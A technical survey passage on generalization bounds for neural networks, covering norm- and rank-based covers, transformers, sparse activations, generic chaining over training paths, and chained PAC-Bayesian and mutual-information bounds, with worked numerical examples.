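Residual networks add a shortcut g(x) to the output of each block of layers. Adding every member of a net for the shortcut to every member of a net for the layers covers the sum, so the scales and entropies add. A block's Lipschitz constant is at most that of the shortcut plus that of the layers it bypasses. With ten blocks and identity shortcuts, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1.1^10 ≈ 2.6 if the bypassed layers in each block have a combined constant of 0.1, and at most 2^10 = 1,024 if they have a combined constant of 1.

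The rest of the proof follows the spectral cover argument, including the entropy integral, so the bound keeps both the product of Lipschitz constants and a depth factor of L^(3/2). The ResNet18 that Graf and colleagues trained showed the same pattern on harder datasets as on CIFAR-10. Constraining the norms reduced the norm-based bound from 1.7 × 10¹¹ to 2.6 × 10⁸ on CIFAR-100 and from 4.5 × 10¹³ to 8.9 × 10⁸ on Tiny ImageNet, while the parameter-counting bound stayed between about 790 and 1,100.

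### Approximately low-rank weights

A W × W matrix of low rank r has about 2Wr free parameters instead of W², so counting parameters gives a much smaller cover. Trained matrices are rarely exactly low rank, but many have singular values that fall off quickly. One reason can be seen in networks without activations. When a matrix A is written as a product of L factors, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is L·Σⱼ σⱼ^(2/L), where the σⱼ are the singular values of A. At ten layers, a singular value of 0.01 adds about 40% as much to this sum as a singular value of 1, so penalizing the squared weights favours setting small singular values to zero.

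Ledent and colleagues turn this into a cover by limiting S = Σⱼ σⱼ^p for some p between 0 and 2. At p = 0 this sum is the rank, and at p = 2 it is the squared Frobenius norm. For one layer, choose a threshold τ and split the matrix into two parts:

- The part with singular values above τ has rank at most S/τ^p. Counting parameters gives it an entropy of order D·S/τ^p, where D is the sum of the layer's input and output widths.
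- The remainder has squared Frobenius norm at most τ²D. A norm-based cover gives it an entropy of order τ²DB²/ε².

The two are equal when τ^(p+2) = Sε²/B², and the total is then, up to logarithms, of order

log N(ε) ≲ D · S^(2/(p+2)) · (B/ε)^(2p/(p+2)).

The exponent of 1/ε in the entropy estimate is 0 at p = 0, 2/3 at p = 1 and 1 at p = 2. It is always below 2, so the entropy integral converges without a cut-off, with a convergence factor of at most 2. For a square matrix, the estimate at p = 2 is roughly the geometric mean of the parameter-counting and norm-based entropies, so it cannot be smaller than both. Any gain over the smaller one has to come from p < 2.

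In a deep network, the product Π of the spectral norms enters the final bound only to the power p/(p + 2). For Π = 32, this factor is 5.7 at p = 2, 2 at p = 0.5 and 1 at p = 0. Positive p also adds powers of the width and depth. The bound holds for all values of p at once, and p can differ between layers, so one can choose the values after training. At p = 0, the required number of examples is of order W·r·L², compared with W²L² for full-rank matrices. One of the two factors of L comes from the logarithm of Π. For five layers of width 1,000 and rank 10, W·r·L² is 250,000, against 25 million at full rank. With 50,000 examples, the rank-10 bound is still vacuous by a factor of about 2.2, before constants and logarithms.

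### Transformers

A transformer takes a sequence of T tokens, each represented by a vector of dimension N. An attention layer replaces each vector with a weighted average of linearly transformed vectors from the whole sequence. To get the weights, the layer computes scores that compare pairs of tokens, then applies a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and normalizes them to sum to 1. The number of parameters does not depend on T, but norm-based bounds that Edelman and colleagues proved in 2022 grow with log T because their cover must be accurate on every token of every example.

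Trauger and Tewari (2023), in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, remove this dependence by covering the weights instead of the outputs. If the absolute entries of a k × d matrix A add up to at most b, then Maurey's lemma approximates A by an average of matrices with a single nonzero entry. Some such average Â is within ε/B of A in Frobenius norm, and the net satisfies

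log N(ε) ≤ (b²B²/ε²) · log(2dk + 1).

For any x of length at most B, Ax and Âx differ by at most ε. Because the cover is accurate on all such inputs, its size does not depend on the number of tokens. In exchange, b is the sum of all the absolute entries, which is at least the (2,1) norm and can be √N times as large for an N × N matrix.

For one layer, Trauger and Tewari peel off the outer matrices and need a cover only for the matrix that produces the scores. For several layers, they compose covers and apply the entropy integral, and their bound still grows exponentially with depth. Each layer can multiply an error in its input by up to s_c·s_v·(1 + 4s_q) times the activation's Lipschitz constant, where s_c, s_v and s_q bound the spectral norms of the layer's output, value and score matrices. The 4 is the softmax's Lipschitz constant of 2, doubled because the scores depend on the input twice.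 Even if these three bounds and the activation's Lipschitz constant are all 1, each layer can multiply the error by 5, so in a 12-layer network the 11 layers above the first can multiply it by 49 million.

Their experiment tests only the dependence on the sequence length T. They trained a one-layer transformer on 300 sequences of zeros and ones, where the label was the majority value at nine fixed positions. For lengths from 20 to 200, with five runs at each, neither the generalization gap nor the sum of the absolute weights showed a trend.

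Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, apply the low-rank split to the score, value and feedforward matrices of every layer. If all are N × N with rank at most r and bounded spectral norms, the leading term of the gap is of order

√(r·L·N·log(nT)/n).

Under the same limits, the 2022 bound is of order C^L·L^(3/2)·√(rN/n), where C is the factor by which a layer can multiply errors. As in other parameter-counting covers, C^L appears only inside a logarithm. The rate above omits this logarithm, so the full dependence on depth is closer to L than to √L when C is above 1. The factor log T returns because the cover for the small singular values again depends on the data. For 12 layers, N = 768 and r = 64, r·L·N is about 590,000, so the bound is informative only with more examples than that, even before including constants and logarithms.

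The analysis covers a simplified transformer with one attention head per layer and no residual connections. Sakai and Imaizumi computed the leading factors for small versions of the language model BERT. Their factor grew more slowly with depth and dimension than the 2022 factor. The best p was 0 for every matrix, partly because each head's attention matrices have rank at most 64 by construction. Sakai and Imaizumi expect the full bounds to be vacuous at these sizes.

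### Sparse activations

In some networks only a few hidden units are active on any one input, although different inputs use different units. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Tight Rademacher Bounds for Sparsely Activated Neural Networks*, study ReLU networks with one hidden layer of W units, at most k of which are active on any input in a set fixed in advance. Inputs have length at most B, and the largest output weight times the largest length of a unit's incoming weights is at most a. If the units have no biases, the bound is

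R̂(outputs) ≤ C·a·B·min{k, √(Wk/n)·log^(3/2)(2n)}.

The factor √(Wk/n) comes from counting activations. If unit j is active on tⱼ examples, the tⱼ add up to at most kn. Suppose that for a given draw of the signs, every possible unit has a signed sum of at most Q√t, where t is the number of examples on which it is active. The signed sum of the network is then at most Q·Σⱼ √tⱼ, which is at most Q·√(W·kn) by Cauchy–Schwarz. Dividing by n gives Q·√(Wk/n).

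To bound Q, Li and colleagues need a cover whose elements are exactly zero on inactive examples. An ordinary approximation can turn a slightly negative ReLU input slightly positive, which creates small errors on all n examples. They therefore approximate the input to within δ and subtract δ before applying the ReLU. The approximation is then zero wherever the unit is inactive and wrong by at most 2δ elsewhere, so the entropy is proportional to the fraction t/n of examples on which the unit is active. A single chain over halving scales handles all values of t together, and they sum over its levels directly instead of integrating. The entropy grows like 1/ε², so each of the roughly ½ log₂ n levels contributes about equally, which produces one of the logarithms.

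The rate is correct up to these logarithms. A matching example has W/k groups of k units, where each group responds to its own direction and has a freely chosen sign. This class has complexity of order a·B·√(Wk/n) once n is at least W/k. The rate also depends on the set of allowed inputs. If the sparsity limit must hold on the whole ball and the units have no biases, then for almost every x, each nonzero unit is active at exactly one of x and −x. At most 2k units can then be nonzero, and the rate improves to k/√n.

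Without using sparsity, the complexity is at most 2aBW/√n. Using sparsity introduces a factor of √(k/W), which reduces the bound tenfold when 1% of the units are active. But it also introduces a factor of log^(3/2)(2n), which is 39 at n = 50,000, and a constant from the proof, which is about 217 for units without biases. With these values, the sparse bound is smaller only if fewer than one unit in 18 million is active.

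### The assumptions and rates compared

The table leaves out constants and most logarithms. The rates are for R̂, with the margin and Lipschitz constants of the loss set to 1. In the last two rows, b bounds the sum of the absolute values of the entries in each matrix, and C is the growth of errors per layer.

| Assumption on the network | Entropy | Rate | Dependence on depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral and (2,1) norms, dense or convolutional | B²R_A²/ε² | B·R_A/√n | Π·L^(3/2) |
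| Frobenius norms Fᵢ | none (peeling) | B·∏Fᵢ·√(L/n) | ∏Fᵢ·√L |
| One hidden layer, path norm κ from initialization | none (peeling) | κB/√n, plus a term for the initial features | one hidden layer only |
| Absolute weights into each unit sum to at most 1 | (L + log d)/ε² | √((L + log d)/n) | √L |
| Rank at most r, width W | W·r·L·(L + log(1/ε)) | L·√(Wr/n) | L |
| One hidden layer, k of W units active | (t/n)·a²B²/ε² per unit | a·B·√(Wk/n) | one hidden layer only |
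| Transformer, absolute entries | b²·C^(2L)·L³/ε² | b·C^L·L^(3/2)/√n | C^L·L^(3/2) |
| Transformer, rank at most r | r·N·L·(L + log(1/ε)) | √(rLN/n) | √L, or L with the omitted logarithm |

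## Applying generic chaining to networks and training paths

The network bounds above come from peeling or from covers, usually combined with the entropy integral. A few papers start from γ₂ instead. Some take the supremum over a class of networks, and others take it over the weights that an optimizer visits during training.

### Shallow ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs

*The Restricted Isometry of ReLU Networks* (Goeßmann and Kutyniok, 2020) studies regression with one hidden layer of W units. Squared error is unbounded, so McDiarmid's inequality and other tools for bounded losses don't apply. The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors in d dimensions. Each unit has a weight vector of length at most c, and its bias divided by that length lies between −c_b and 0.83, where c_b is between 1 and 3.

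The goal is an event that they call the neural restricted isometry property. For every network f in the class at once,

(1 − η)·E f(x)² ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ f(xᵢ)² ≤ (1 + η)·E f(x)².

Suppose the labels come from a network f* in the class. The difference f − f* is then a network with 2W units. If the property holds for all such differences, a network that fits the sample well is also close to f* on new data, however the optimizer found it. With noisy labels the guarantee is weaker. As n grows, the bound on the root mean square error approaches three times the error of f*, plus an allowance for imperfect training.

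Goeßmann and Kutyniok measure the distance between two networks f and g by the smallest C for which E exp(|f(x) − g(x)|²/C²) ≤ 2. Unlike the empirical L2 distance, this sub-Gaussian distance depends on the input distribution and not on the sample. To build a net, they discretize the direction, length and bias of each unit's weights, which gives an entropy of order Wd·log(Wc/ε). Generic chaining then bounds the deviation of the mean squares by roughly 2Wc·γ₂/√n, where 2Wc is the size of the largest network.

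At this point they need a number for γ₂, and they get it from Dudley's integral:

γ₂ ≤ 4.1 ∫ √log N(u) du ≤ 16.4·W^(3/2)·c·√(d + 8c_b + 0.17).

For networks with E f(x)² ≥ 1, the property holds with probability at least 1 − 17e^(−u/4) if

n ≥ W³c²(d + 8c_b + 0.17) · max{C₁u/η, C₂W²c²(u/η)²}.

When the second term is larger, n must grow like W⁵c⁴d. A factor W³c² comes from the square of γ₂ and a factor W²c² from the square of the network's size. If c is of order 1/W, so that the network averages its units instead of summing them, the requirement falls to order Wd, the number of weights. But the constants in the proof are large. With ten units, ten inputs, c = c_b = 1, η = 1/2 and 95% confidence, the proof requires about 3 × 10¹⁶ examples for a network with 110 weights and biases.

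The rate is also slow. With noiseless labels and a perfect fit to the sample, the number of examples needed to guarantee a root mean square error of t is proportional to 1/t⁴, so halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as much data. The guaranteed mean squared error therefore falls like 1/√n. Localization improves on this rate when the best function has no error.

### A localized γ₂

Li, Liu and Shi (2026) use localization in *Shallow ReLU^s Networks in L^p-Type and Sobolev Spaces*. Their networks have one hidden layer with the activation max{0, z}^s, which is ReLU for s = 1. Training minimizes the mean squared error plus a penalty on the path norm, and the labels contain sub-Gaussian noise.

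Let γ₂(r) be the γ₂ functional of a restricted set of functions. The set contains the differences between networks of path norm at most M, together with scaled-down copies of these differences, as long as their root mean square value on the sample is at most r. Let Z(r) be the largest correlation between the noise and any function in this set. Generic chaining gives

P(Z(r) ≥ Cγ₂(r)/√n + t) ≤ C′ exp(−nt²/(4C²r²)).

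The estimation error is then of order r² plus the error of approximating the true function by a network, where r is the critical radius at which Cγ₂(r)/√n = r².

To find this radius, Li, Liu and Shi bound γ₂(r) by the entropy integral from 0 to 2r. The entropy of their class grows like (M/u)^k with k = 2d/(d + 2s + 1), up to a logarithm. Since k is below 2, the integral converges, and for target functions of bounded complexity the mean squared error is of order

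n^(−(d+2s+1)/(2d+2s+1)) · log n.

For ReLU networks with ten inputs, this rate is n^(−0.57) log n. A lower bound shows that no estimator can improve on it by more than the logarithmic factor, so using γ₂ could not have improved the exponent.

This approach allows a weaker assumption on the noise than an earlier argument for a different path norm, which relied on concentration inequalities that require bounded or Gaussian noise. But even this gain doesn't depend on γ₂. A chain through ordinary nets gives a tail bound of the same form, with the entropy integral in place of γ₂(r), if one keeps track of the failure probability at every level.

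### Why the last step is an entropy integral

Other papers also use covering numbers instead of calculating γ₂ directly. *Community Detection Guarantees Using Embeddings Learned by Node2Vec* (2023) analyses a method that learns a vector for each node of a graph. It bounds Talagrand's functionals for balls of radius A in m dimensions using the covering number (3A/ε)^m. *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026) uses covering numbers without introducing γ₂, because the localized Gaussian supremum over its network class "cannot be evaluated directly". Its integral runs only from a scale of order r² to r, because the condition that defines the critical radius allows an error of order r².

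A good partition has to be fine around the functions that are hard to approximate and coarse elsewhere. Building one for a network class requires knowing which weight settings produce functions far from all the others. The available estimates give only the number of balls of a given radius needed to cover the whole class, and from them one can compute the entropy integral.

For the classes in these papers, Dudley's integral loses little compared with generic chaining. When the entropy is p log(3/u), Dudley's integral is 1.42√p and Sudakov's rectangle is 1.05√p, so if the entropy estimate is accurate, no choice of partitions can improve the bound by more than a constant factor. For the entropy in Li, Liu and Shi, the same comparison shows that generic chaining could improve the bound by a factor of at most about (d + 2s + 1)/(2s + 1), up to constants and logarithms. With ReLU (s = 1), this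 factor is 4.3 for ten inputs and 34 for a hundred.

Generic chaining could save more for the covers built with Maurey's lemma, whose entropy grows like 1/u². There the entropy integral can exceed the generic chaining bound by up to the maximum factor, which is of order log n (10.8 at n = 50,000). None of these papers constructs a partition for such a class. Even saving the full factor of 10.8 would only reduce the spectral bound for the five-layer network from about 32,000 to about 3,000.

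Generic chaining can also be applied with a network's inputs as the index set. *On the convergence of gradient descent for two layer neural networks* (Li, 2019) uses a proof that requires a matrix of averages over the hidden units to be close to its expected value for all pairs of inputs at once. A union bound over the training examples would make the required width depend on their number. Chaining over the input domain, which lies in a ball in d dimensions, gives γ₂ ≤ C√d, so a width of order d is enough for any number of examples. Covering numbers would give the same order for such a domain.

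Li's conclusion that the training loss then falls exponentially fast doesn't follow. The proof shows that every entry of the expected matrix is at least some λ > 0, then treats λ as a lower bound on the eigenvalues. But a matrix whose entries all equal λ has eigenvalue zero in every direction whose coordinates sum to zero, so training errors that sum to zero need not shrink.

### Chaining over the weights that training visits

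A uniform bound over a class covers networks that training would never reach. *Generalization Bounds using Lower Tail Exponents in Stochastic Optimizers* (Hodgkinson, Simsekli and colleagues, 2022; first appeared in 2021) instead bounds the largest generalization gap along the path of weights w₀, …, w_m that an optimizer visits near the end of training.

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and is K-Lipschitz in the weights. Two weight vectors more than 1/K apart can't differ in loss by more than 1, so it is enough to look at distances up to 1/K. The complexity of the path is its normalized Fernique–Talagrand functional, which is the majorizing measure form of γ₂:

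Γ = inf_μ sup_w K ∫₀^(1/K) √(log(1/μ(B(w, r)))) dr,

where μ is a probability distribution on the path. With probability at least 1 − δ, every weight vector on the path has a gap of at most

C·[Γ + √(log(1/δ) + I)]/√n.

The term I appears because the path depends on the training data, and it is a worst-case version of the mutual information between the two. Any event has probability at most e^I times the probability it would have if the path were independent of the training data. The chaining argument is valid for an independent path, so a bound for the actual path multiplies the failure probability by e^I, which adds I under the square root.

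With 200 visited points, the uniform distribution gives each ball a mass of at least 1/200, so Γ is at most √log 200 = 2.3. It reaches this value if all the points are more than 1/K apart. If they form ten tight clusters of 20, with the clusters far apart, Γ is close to √log 10 = 1.5. Clustering therefore changes a term that is already small, since 2.3/√50,000 is 0.010. If the path were independent of the data, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the 200 points would limit every gap to 0.0095 with 95% confidence, with no unknown constant. The only estimate of C that Hodgkinson and colleagues found is about 296, which would turn 0.010 into 3.0, though they think this estimate is far too large.

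Whether the bound is useful therefore depends mainly on I. Keeping √(I/n) below 0.1 at n = 50,000 requires I below 500. Each step of stochastic gradient descent is computed from particular training examples, so I can be far larger, or even infinite.

### The lower tail exponent

The functional Γ is hard to interpret, so Hodgkinson and colleagues relate it to the optimizer's step lengths. Suppose that near a minimum, the probability of a step shorter than r is roughly proportional to r^α for small r, where α is the lower tail exponent. Halving r divides this probability by 4 if α = 2 and by 1,024 if α = 10. When α is small, very short steps are therefore common, and the path consists of tight clusters with occasional jumps between them. Gaussian steps in p dimensions have α = p.

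If some distribution μ on a continuous path gives every ball of radius r a mass of at least (ar)^α for some constant a, then √(log(1/μ)) is at most √α·√(log(1/(ar))), and Γ is at most of order √α. For sufficiently regular paths, α is the fractal dimension.

An actual training path is a finite set, so its fractal dimension is zero. The proof instead treats the optimizer as a Markov process, in which the next step depends only on the current state. It bounds the expected covering number of the path by how rarely the process stays near its current position, then applies the entropy integral. As with the network classes, using the entropy integral instead of γ₂ loosens the bound, and here the loss is large. The resulting bound on Γ contains a term (p + 2) log 3 under the square root, where p is the number of weights. With a million weights, the bound is at least 1,048 before constants, although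 Γ itself is at most 2.3 for 200 points. Hodgkinson and colleagues do not expect this bound to be sharp, and they use it only to argue that Γ should increase with α.

Their final result bounds Γ by a multiple of √α, up to an arbitrarily small addition to α, but the multiplier depends on the dimension. The result also requires the path to be close to a random walk. The error from this approximation is m√log(m + 1) times the largest discrepancy in any one step, where m is the number of steps. With 200 steps, a discrepancy above 1/200 makes the result weaker than the trivial bound.

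### What the measurements found

Hodgkinson and colleagues trained five- and seven-layer fully connected networks and a nine-layer convolutional network on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They varied the step size from 0.002 to 0.35 and used batches of 50 or 100 examples. After each network reached 100% training accuracy, they ran 200 more steps and estimated α from the step lengths. In every configuration, a larger α was associated with a larger generalization gap, with p-values from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴.

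These experiments test the predicted correlation and do not evaluate the bound. The estimated α also varied steadily with the ratio of step size to batch size, which is known to affect generalization on its own. The authors acknowledge that α may correlate with the gap only through such settings, and that estimates of α above about 5 are less reliable. In a simulation of random walks in the plane with α set below 1, Γ increased with α, but at small values it appeared to follow log α instead of √α.

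The one exception to the pattern among these papers is in an appendix, which directly computes γ₂ for a neural network's training path. For a finite set of points, the unknown is a list of probabilities μ₁, …, μ_m, one for each point, and the integral for each point is a finite sum. To compute it, one sorts the other points by distance and adds up the gaps between successive distances, each multiplied by the square root of the log of one over the mass already inside the ball around the point. The largest of these sums is a convex function of the probabilities, so gradient descent can minimize it. Because the set is finite and known, nobody has to construct a partition by hand.

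They calculated Γ for the last 50 training steps of a three-layer network with 20 hidden units, trained to predict wine quality. Γ correlated strongly with test error across different step sizes, batch sizes, and levels of weight decay and input noise. They limited the calculation to small models because the optimization becomes hard to solve accurately in high dimensions.

### Later bounds for training paths

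Later work still studied the training path but mostly replaced γ₂ with other measures. In *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets*, Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues (2024) use PAC-Bayesian theory, which compares a distribution learned from the data with one fixed in advance. They extend it to algorithms that output a set of weight vectors, and prove uniform bounds over the paths of Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added Gaussian noise.

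*A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) includes a path bound that uses only a single net. For a loss between 0 and 1, the largest gap along the path is at most

2Kε + 2√(2 log N(ε)/n) + 3√((I + log(1/δ))/(2n)).

As ε goes to zero, the covering number becomes the number of points. At n = 50,000, the middle term is then 0.029 for 200 points and only 0.047 for a million, so chaining can improve little.

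*Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (2024) replaces the covering number with measures of the training path's shape. In its simplest form, one of these measures is the total length of the shortest tree that connects all the points the path visits. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) computed such measures for diffusion models trained with the Adam optimizer and found that they correlate very well with the generalization gap.

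The earlier bounds still contained the information term I, which nobody could compute for ordinary training. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) removes this term. Its bound adds the Rademacher complexity of the visited set to a stability parameter, which measures how much the set changes when one training example changes. The topological bounds can therefore be fully computed for optimizers used in practice.

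## Making the bound depend on the trained network

A single bound for a whole class has to cover the worst function in it, such as a network that memorizes the training set and fails everywhere else, even if training never finds that network. But a guarantee that holds for every function at once can have the form L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + B(f), where B(f) is small for some functions and large for others.

### Unequal shares of the failure probability

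Suppose the class is finite or countable. Before seeing the data, give each function f a weight π(f), with the weights adding up to 1, and allow Hoeffding's inequality to fail for f with probability π(f)·δ. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f satisfies

L(f) − L̂(f) ≤ √((log(1/π(f)) + log(1/δ)) / (2n)).

With 10^1000 functions, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, equal weights give a bound of 0.152 for every function. If 100 favoured functions share half of the total weight and the rest share the other half, the bound falls to 0.009 for each favoured function and rises by about 0.00002 for the others. The gain is useful only if training tends to return one of the 100.

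The distribution π, called a prior, only divides the penalty for making the statement uniform among the functions. Audibert and Bousquet (2007), in *Combining PAC-Bayesian and Generic Chaining Bounds*, stress that it need not express any belief about which function is right. The prior must be fixed before the data arrive. Otherwise one could train a lookup table, put all the prior's weight on it, and wrongly conclude that its gap is at most 0.0055.

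In an uncountable class, a smooth prior gives every single function weight zero, and the bound becomes infinite. PAC-Bayesian bounds avoid this by considering a predictor that draws its function at random from a distribution ρ, which may depend on the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average gap under every ρ is at most of order

√((KL(ρ, π) + log(1/δ)) / n),

where KL(ρ, π), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(ρ/π) under ρ. If ρ is the prior restricted to a region of prior mass m, the divergence is log(1/m). As the region shrinks to one function, m goes to zero and the bound blows up again. An ordinary trained network is one function, so this is the case that matters.

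### Chained PAC-Bayes

Chaining removes the blow-up because a chain depends on a function only through the partition pieces that contain it. In a first version, *PAC-Bayesian Generic Chaining*, Audibert and Bousquet (2003) observed that majorizing measures can serve as priors on the set of classifiers. The 2007 paper uses nested partitions of the class, a representative function in each piece, and a separate prior πⱼ for each level j. As in generic chaining, f is the sum of a starting function f₀ and a series of links between successive representatives.

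The proof applies a PAC-Bayesian bound to each link. Let D² be the average squared length of the level-j links under ρ, measured on the training sample and a ghost sample together. For any λ > 0 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average difference between the link's mean on the ghost sample and its mean on the training sample is at most

2λD²/n + (KL + log(1/δ))/λ.

Here KL compares ρ and πⱼ only through the probabilities they give to the pieces at level j. With the best λ, this becomes 2√2·D·√((KL + log(1/δ))/n). Since the best λ depends on the data, the proof takes another union bound over many values of λ, which raises the constant from 2.8 to 3.7 and adds a smaller term.

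When ρ is concentrated on one function f, the divergence at level j is log(1/πⱼ(Aⱼ(f))), where Aⱼ(f) is the piece that contains f. This is finite as long as the piece has positive prior mass, even if f itself has none. Suppose the pieces at level j have diameter at most 2⁻ʲ and neither they nor the priors depend on the data. Then, up to a confidence term, the gap of f exceeds the gap of f₀ by at most

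(C/√n) Σⱼ 2⁻ʲ √(log(1/πⱼ(Aⱼ(f)))).

The sum starts at the first level where f and f₀ have different representatives, so functions close to f₀ get a smaller bound. Taking the largest value of this bound over all f gives back a generic chaining bound for the class.

Audibert and Bousquet describe this as the first PAC-Bayesian bound that stays finite at a single function. But in general it contains an average over the ghost sample, so one can't compute it from the training data, and they leave open how to build the partitions for an actual class. *PAC-Bayesian Transportation Bound* (2019) adds that the chain must start from one fixed predictor, and that the result doesn't help convert an ordinary PAC-Bayesian guarantee for a random predictor into one for a deterministic predictor.

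### Chained mutual information

*Chaining Mutual Information and Tightening Generalization Bounds* (Asadi, Abbe and Verdú, 2018) starts from a different weakness of the union bound, which ignores how the algorithm chooses its output. If an algorithm picks one of N sub-Gaussian variables of width s, the expected value of its choice is at most s√(2 log N). An inequality due to Russo and Zou replaces log N with the mutual information between the choice and the variables. An algorithm that ignores the data has zero mutual information, so its expected gap is zero.

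Applying this inequality to each level of a chain gives a bound on the expected gap of the trained function f̂. Let Iₖ be the mutual information between the training sample and the level-k piece that contains f̂. If each piece at level k fits in a ball of radius 2⁻ᵏ, then

E[L(f̂) − L̂(f̂)] ≤ (3√2/√n) Σₖ≥₁ 2⁻ᵏ √Iₖ.

The factor 3 comes from the length of the links, as in Dudley's integral. Since Iₖ is at most the logarithm of the number of pieces, the bound is never worse than the corresponding class-wide sum. The bound uses a crude distance, the largest difference between two losses on any example, because the proof works directly with the gaps and uses no random signs.

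Their example shows how chaining helps. Let G be a standard Gaussian vector in the plane, and let X_t be the inner product of G with the unit vector t. An algorithm that sees G returns the direction t that maximizes X_t with probability q, and otherwise returns a random direction. The expected value of X at its output is 1.253q. The mutual information between G and the output is infinite when q > 0, because with probability q the output is exactly the direction of G. Ordinary chaining gives a finite bound of 19.04, but this bound is the same for every q because it ignores the algorithm.

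Chaining helps because the approximate value of the output angle gives little information about G. With the circle divided into 1,024 arcs and q = 1/20, the arc that contains the output gives 0.15 units of information about G, compared with log 1,024 = 6.9 for an algorithm that always maximizes. The information grows without limit as the arcs shrink, but the factor 2⁻ᵏ decreases much faster than the information grows.

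| Probability q of maximizing | True expected value | Mutual information bound | Chaining bound | Chained mutual information bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 0.063 | infinite | 19.04 | 1.10 |
| 1/100 | 0.013 | infinite | 19.04 | 0.24 |
| 1/400 | 0.003 | infinite | 19.04 | 0.06 |

The advantage disappears at q = 1. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) points out that the chained bound in this example is again 19.04 for an algorithm that simply minimizes the training loss.

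A deterministic algorithm can still benefit if it usually lands in a small part of the class. Asadi and colleagues prove a version of the entropy integral for an algorithm whose output lies in a subset T₁ with probability α and in the rest, T₂, otherwise. At each scale, the metric entropy is replaced by

α log N(T₁) + (1 − α) log N(T₂) + H(α),

where H(α) is at most log 2. If the entropies at some scale are 100 for T₁ and 10,000 for T₂, and α = 0.99, the expression is 199. The contribution of that scale, which depends on the square root, falls by a factor of about 7.

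Asadi and Abbe later applied the approach to neural networks, using entropic regularization at several levels. *Stochastic Chaining and Strengthened Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2022) uses a randomized chain to overcome difficulties in applying the original method. *Chained Generalisation Bounds* (2022) gives a general method for chaining other information-theoretic bounds. It does not establish in general whether the chained version is tighter, though the gain can be large when the algorithm's outputs are very concentrated.

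All these quantities average over training sets, and Iₖ is unknown for ordinary training. Someone with one training set and one trained network needs a bound that holds with high probability for that network.

### Pointwise dimension

Li and Xu replace the pieces of a partition with balls. Fix a prior π on the class before seeing the data, and let B(f, ε) be the set of functions within distance ε of f. The pointwise dimension of f at scale ε is

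log(1/π(B(f, ε))).

It is small if the prior puts a lot of mass near f. Unlike the metric entropy, it belongs to one function.

PAC-Bayes gives a bound in terms of this quantity in a few lines. Take ρ to be the prior restricted to B(f, ε), so that KL(ρ, π) is exactly the pointwise dimension. Measure distance by the difference between two functions' generalization gaps. Then the gap of f is within ε of the average gap under ρ, and with probability at least 1 − δ every f satisfies

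L(f) − L̂(f) ≤ (5/4)·inf over ε of [ε + √((log(1/π(B(f, ε))) + log(M/δ)) / (2n))].

The number M, which is 11 for n = 50,000, comes from a union bound over λ. The gap distance is unknown, but any larger distance also works, because it gives smaller balls.

For example, suppose a network has a million weights in a ball of radius 1, and moving the weights by u changes no loss by more than u/2. The gap distance is then at most the distance between the weights. Half of the prior is uniform on the whole ball, and half is uniform on the ball's intersection with a fixed 100-dimensional subspace. Suppose training ends at weights 0.01 away from this subspace. The ball of radius 0.02 around the final weights contains the ball of radius 0.01 around their projection onto the subspace. This smaller ball has prior mass at least ½·(0.01/2)^100, so the pointwise dimension is at most 531, and the bound is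 0.12 with 95% confidence. For weights far from the subspace, the dimension is in the millions and the bound is vacuous. Any bound on the largest gap that uses the covering number of the whole ball is also vacuous.

When the radius ε falls below 0.01, the balls around the trained weights miss the subspace, and the pointwise dimension measured by weight distance jumps from about 500 to more than 4.6 million. Fractal dimensions describe the limit as ε goes to zero, where this network has its full dimension, in the millions. Li and Xu argue that generalization depends instead on the geometry at a finite scale.

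This example works only because the subspace was fixed in advance and training happened to end near it. Nobody knows in advance where training will take an ordinary network, so a useful prior has to cover many possibilities. One also cannot find the prior mass of a ball by simulation, because with a pointwise dimension of 531, it would take about 10²³⁰ random draws from the prior to hit the ball once.

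### The multiscale theorem

The chained version integrates the pointwise dimension over scales. Li and Xu prove that, for losses between 0 and 1 and a prior independent of the sample, with probability at least 1 − δ every f satisfies

L(f) − L̂(f) ≤ C·(inf over a of [a + (1/√n) ∫ₐ^√2 √(log(1/π(B(f, ε)))) dε] + √(log(2 log(2n)/δ)/n)).

The squared distance is now the mean squared difference between two losses on the sample plus its expected value on new data. C is an absolute constant that the proof does not evaluate. The integrand depends on f, whereas Dudley's integral contains the covering number of the whole class. The cut-off a can also differ between functions. In the million-weight example, the infimum is at most about 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the best single scale under the same distance, both before multiplying by C. Maurer, and later Chu and Raginsky, had proved similar point-by-point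 bounds for random processes, and Li and Xu credit these bounds as direct precedents.

The proof has three steps:

1. Pair each training example with a ghost example and attach a random sign to each pair. For any fixed subset of the class, the majorizing measure bound limits the largest signed difference by the largest complexity in the subset, where the complexity of f is the infimum above.
2. Sort the functions into shells according to the square of their complexity, doubling the limit from one shell to the next. Within a shell, every function's squared complexity is within a factor of 2 of the largest, so the bound for the shell is a bound for each member. For n = 50,000 about 33 shells are enough, and a union bound over them produces the log(2n) inside the confidence term.
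3. Remove the signs by symmetry, then average over the ghost sample, which turns distances on the ghost sample into expected distances on new data.

In Step 1, the majorizing measure bound for a subset requires a prior on that subset, but the theorem needs one prior for all subsets. Li and Xu resolve this by moving the mass at each function g to the member of the subset nearest to g. If g is within ε of some f in the subset, its mass ends up within 2ε of f. The ball of radius 2ε around f therefore has at least as much mass under the new prior as the ball of radius ε around f has under the old one, so the change increases the bound by at most a constant factor.

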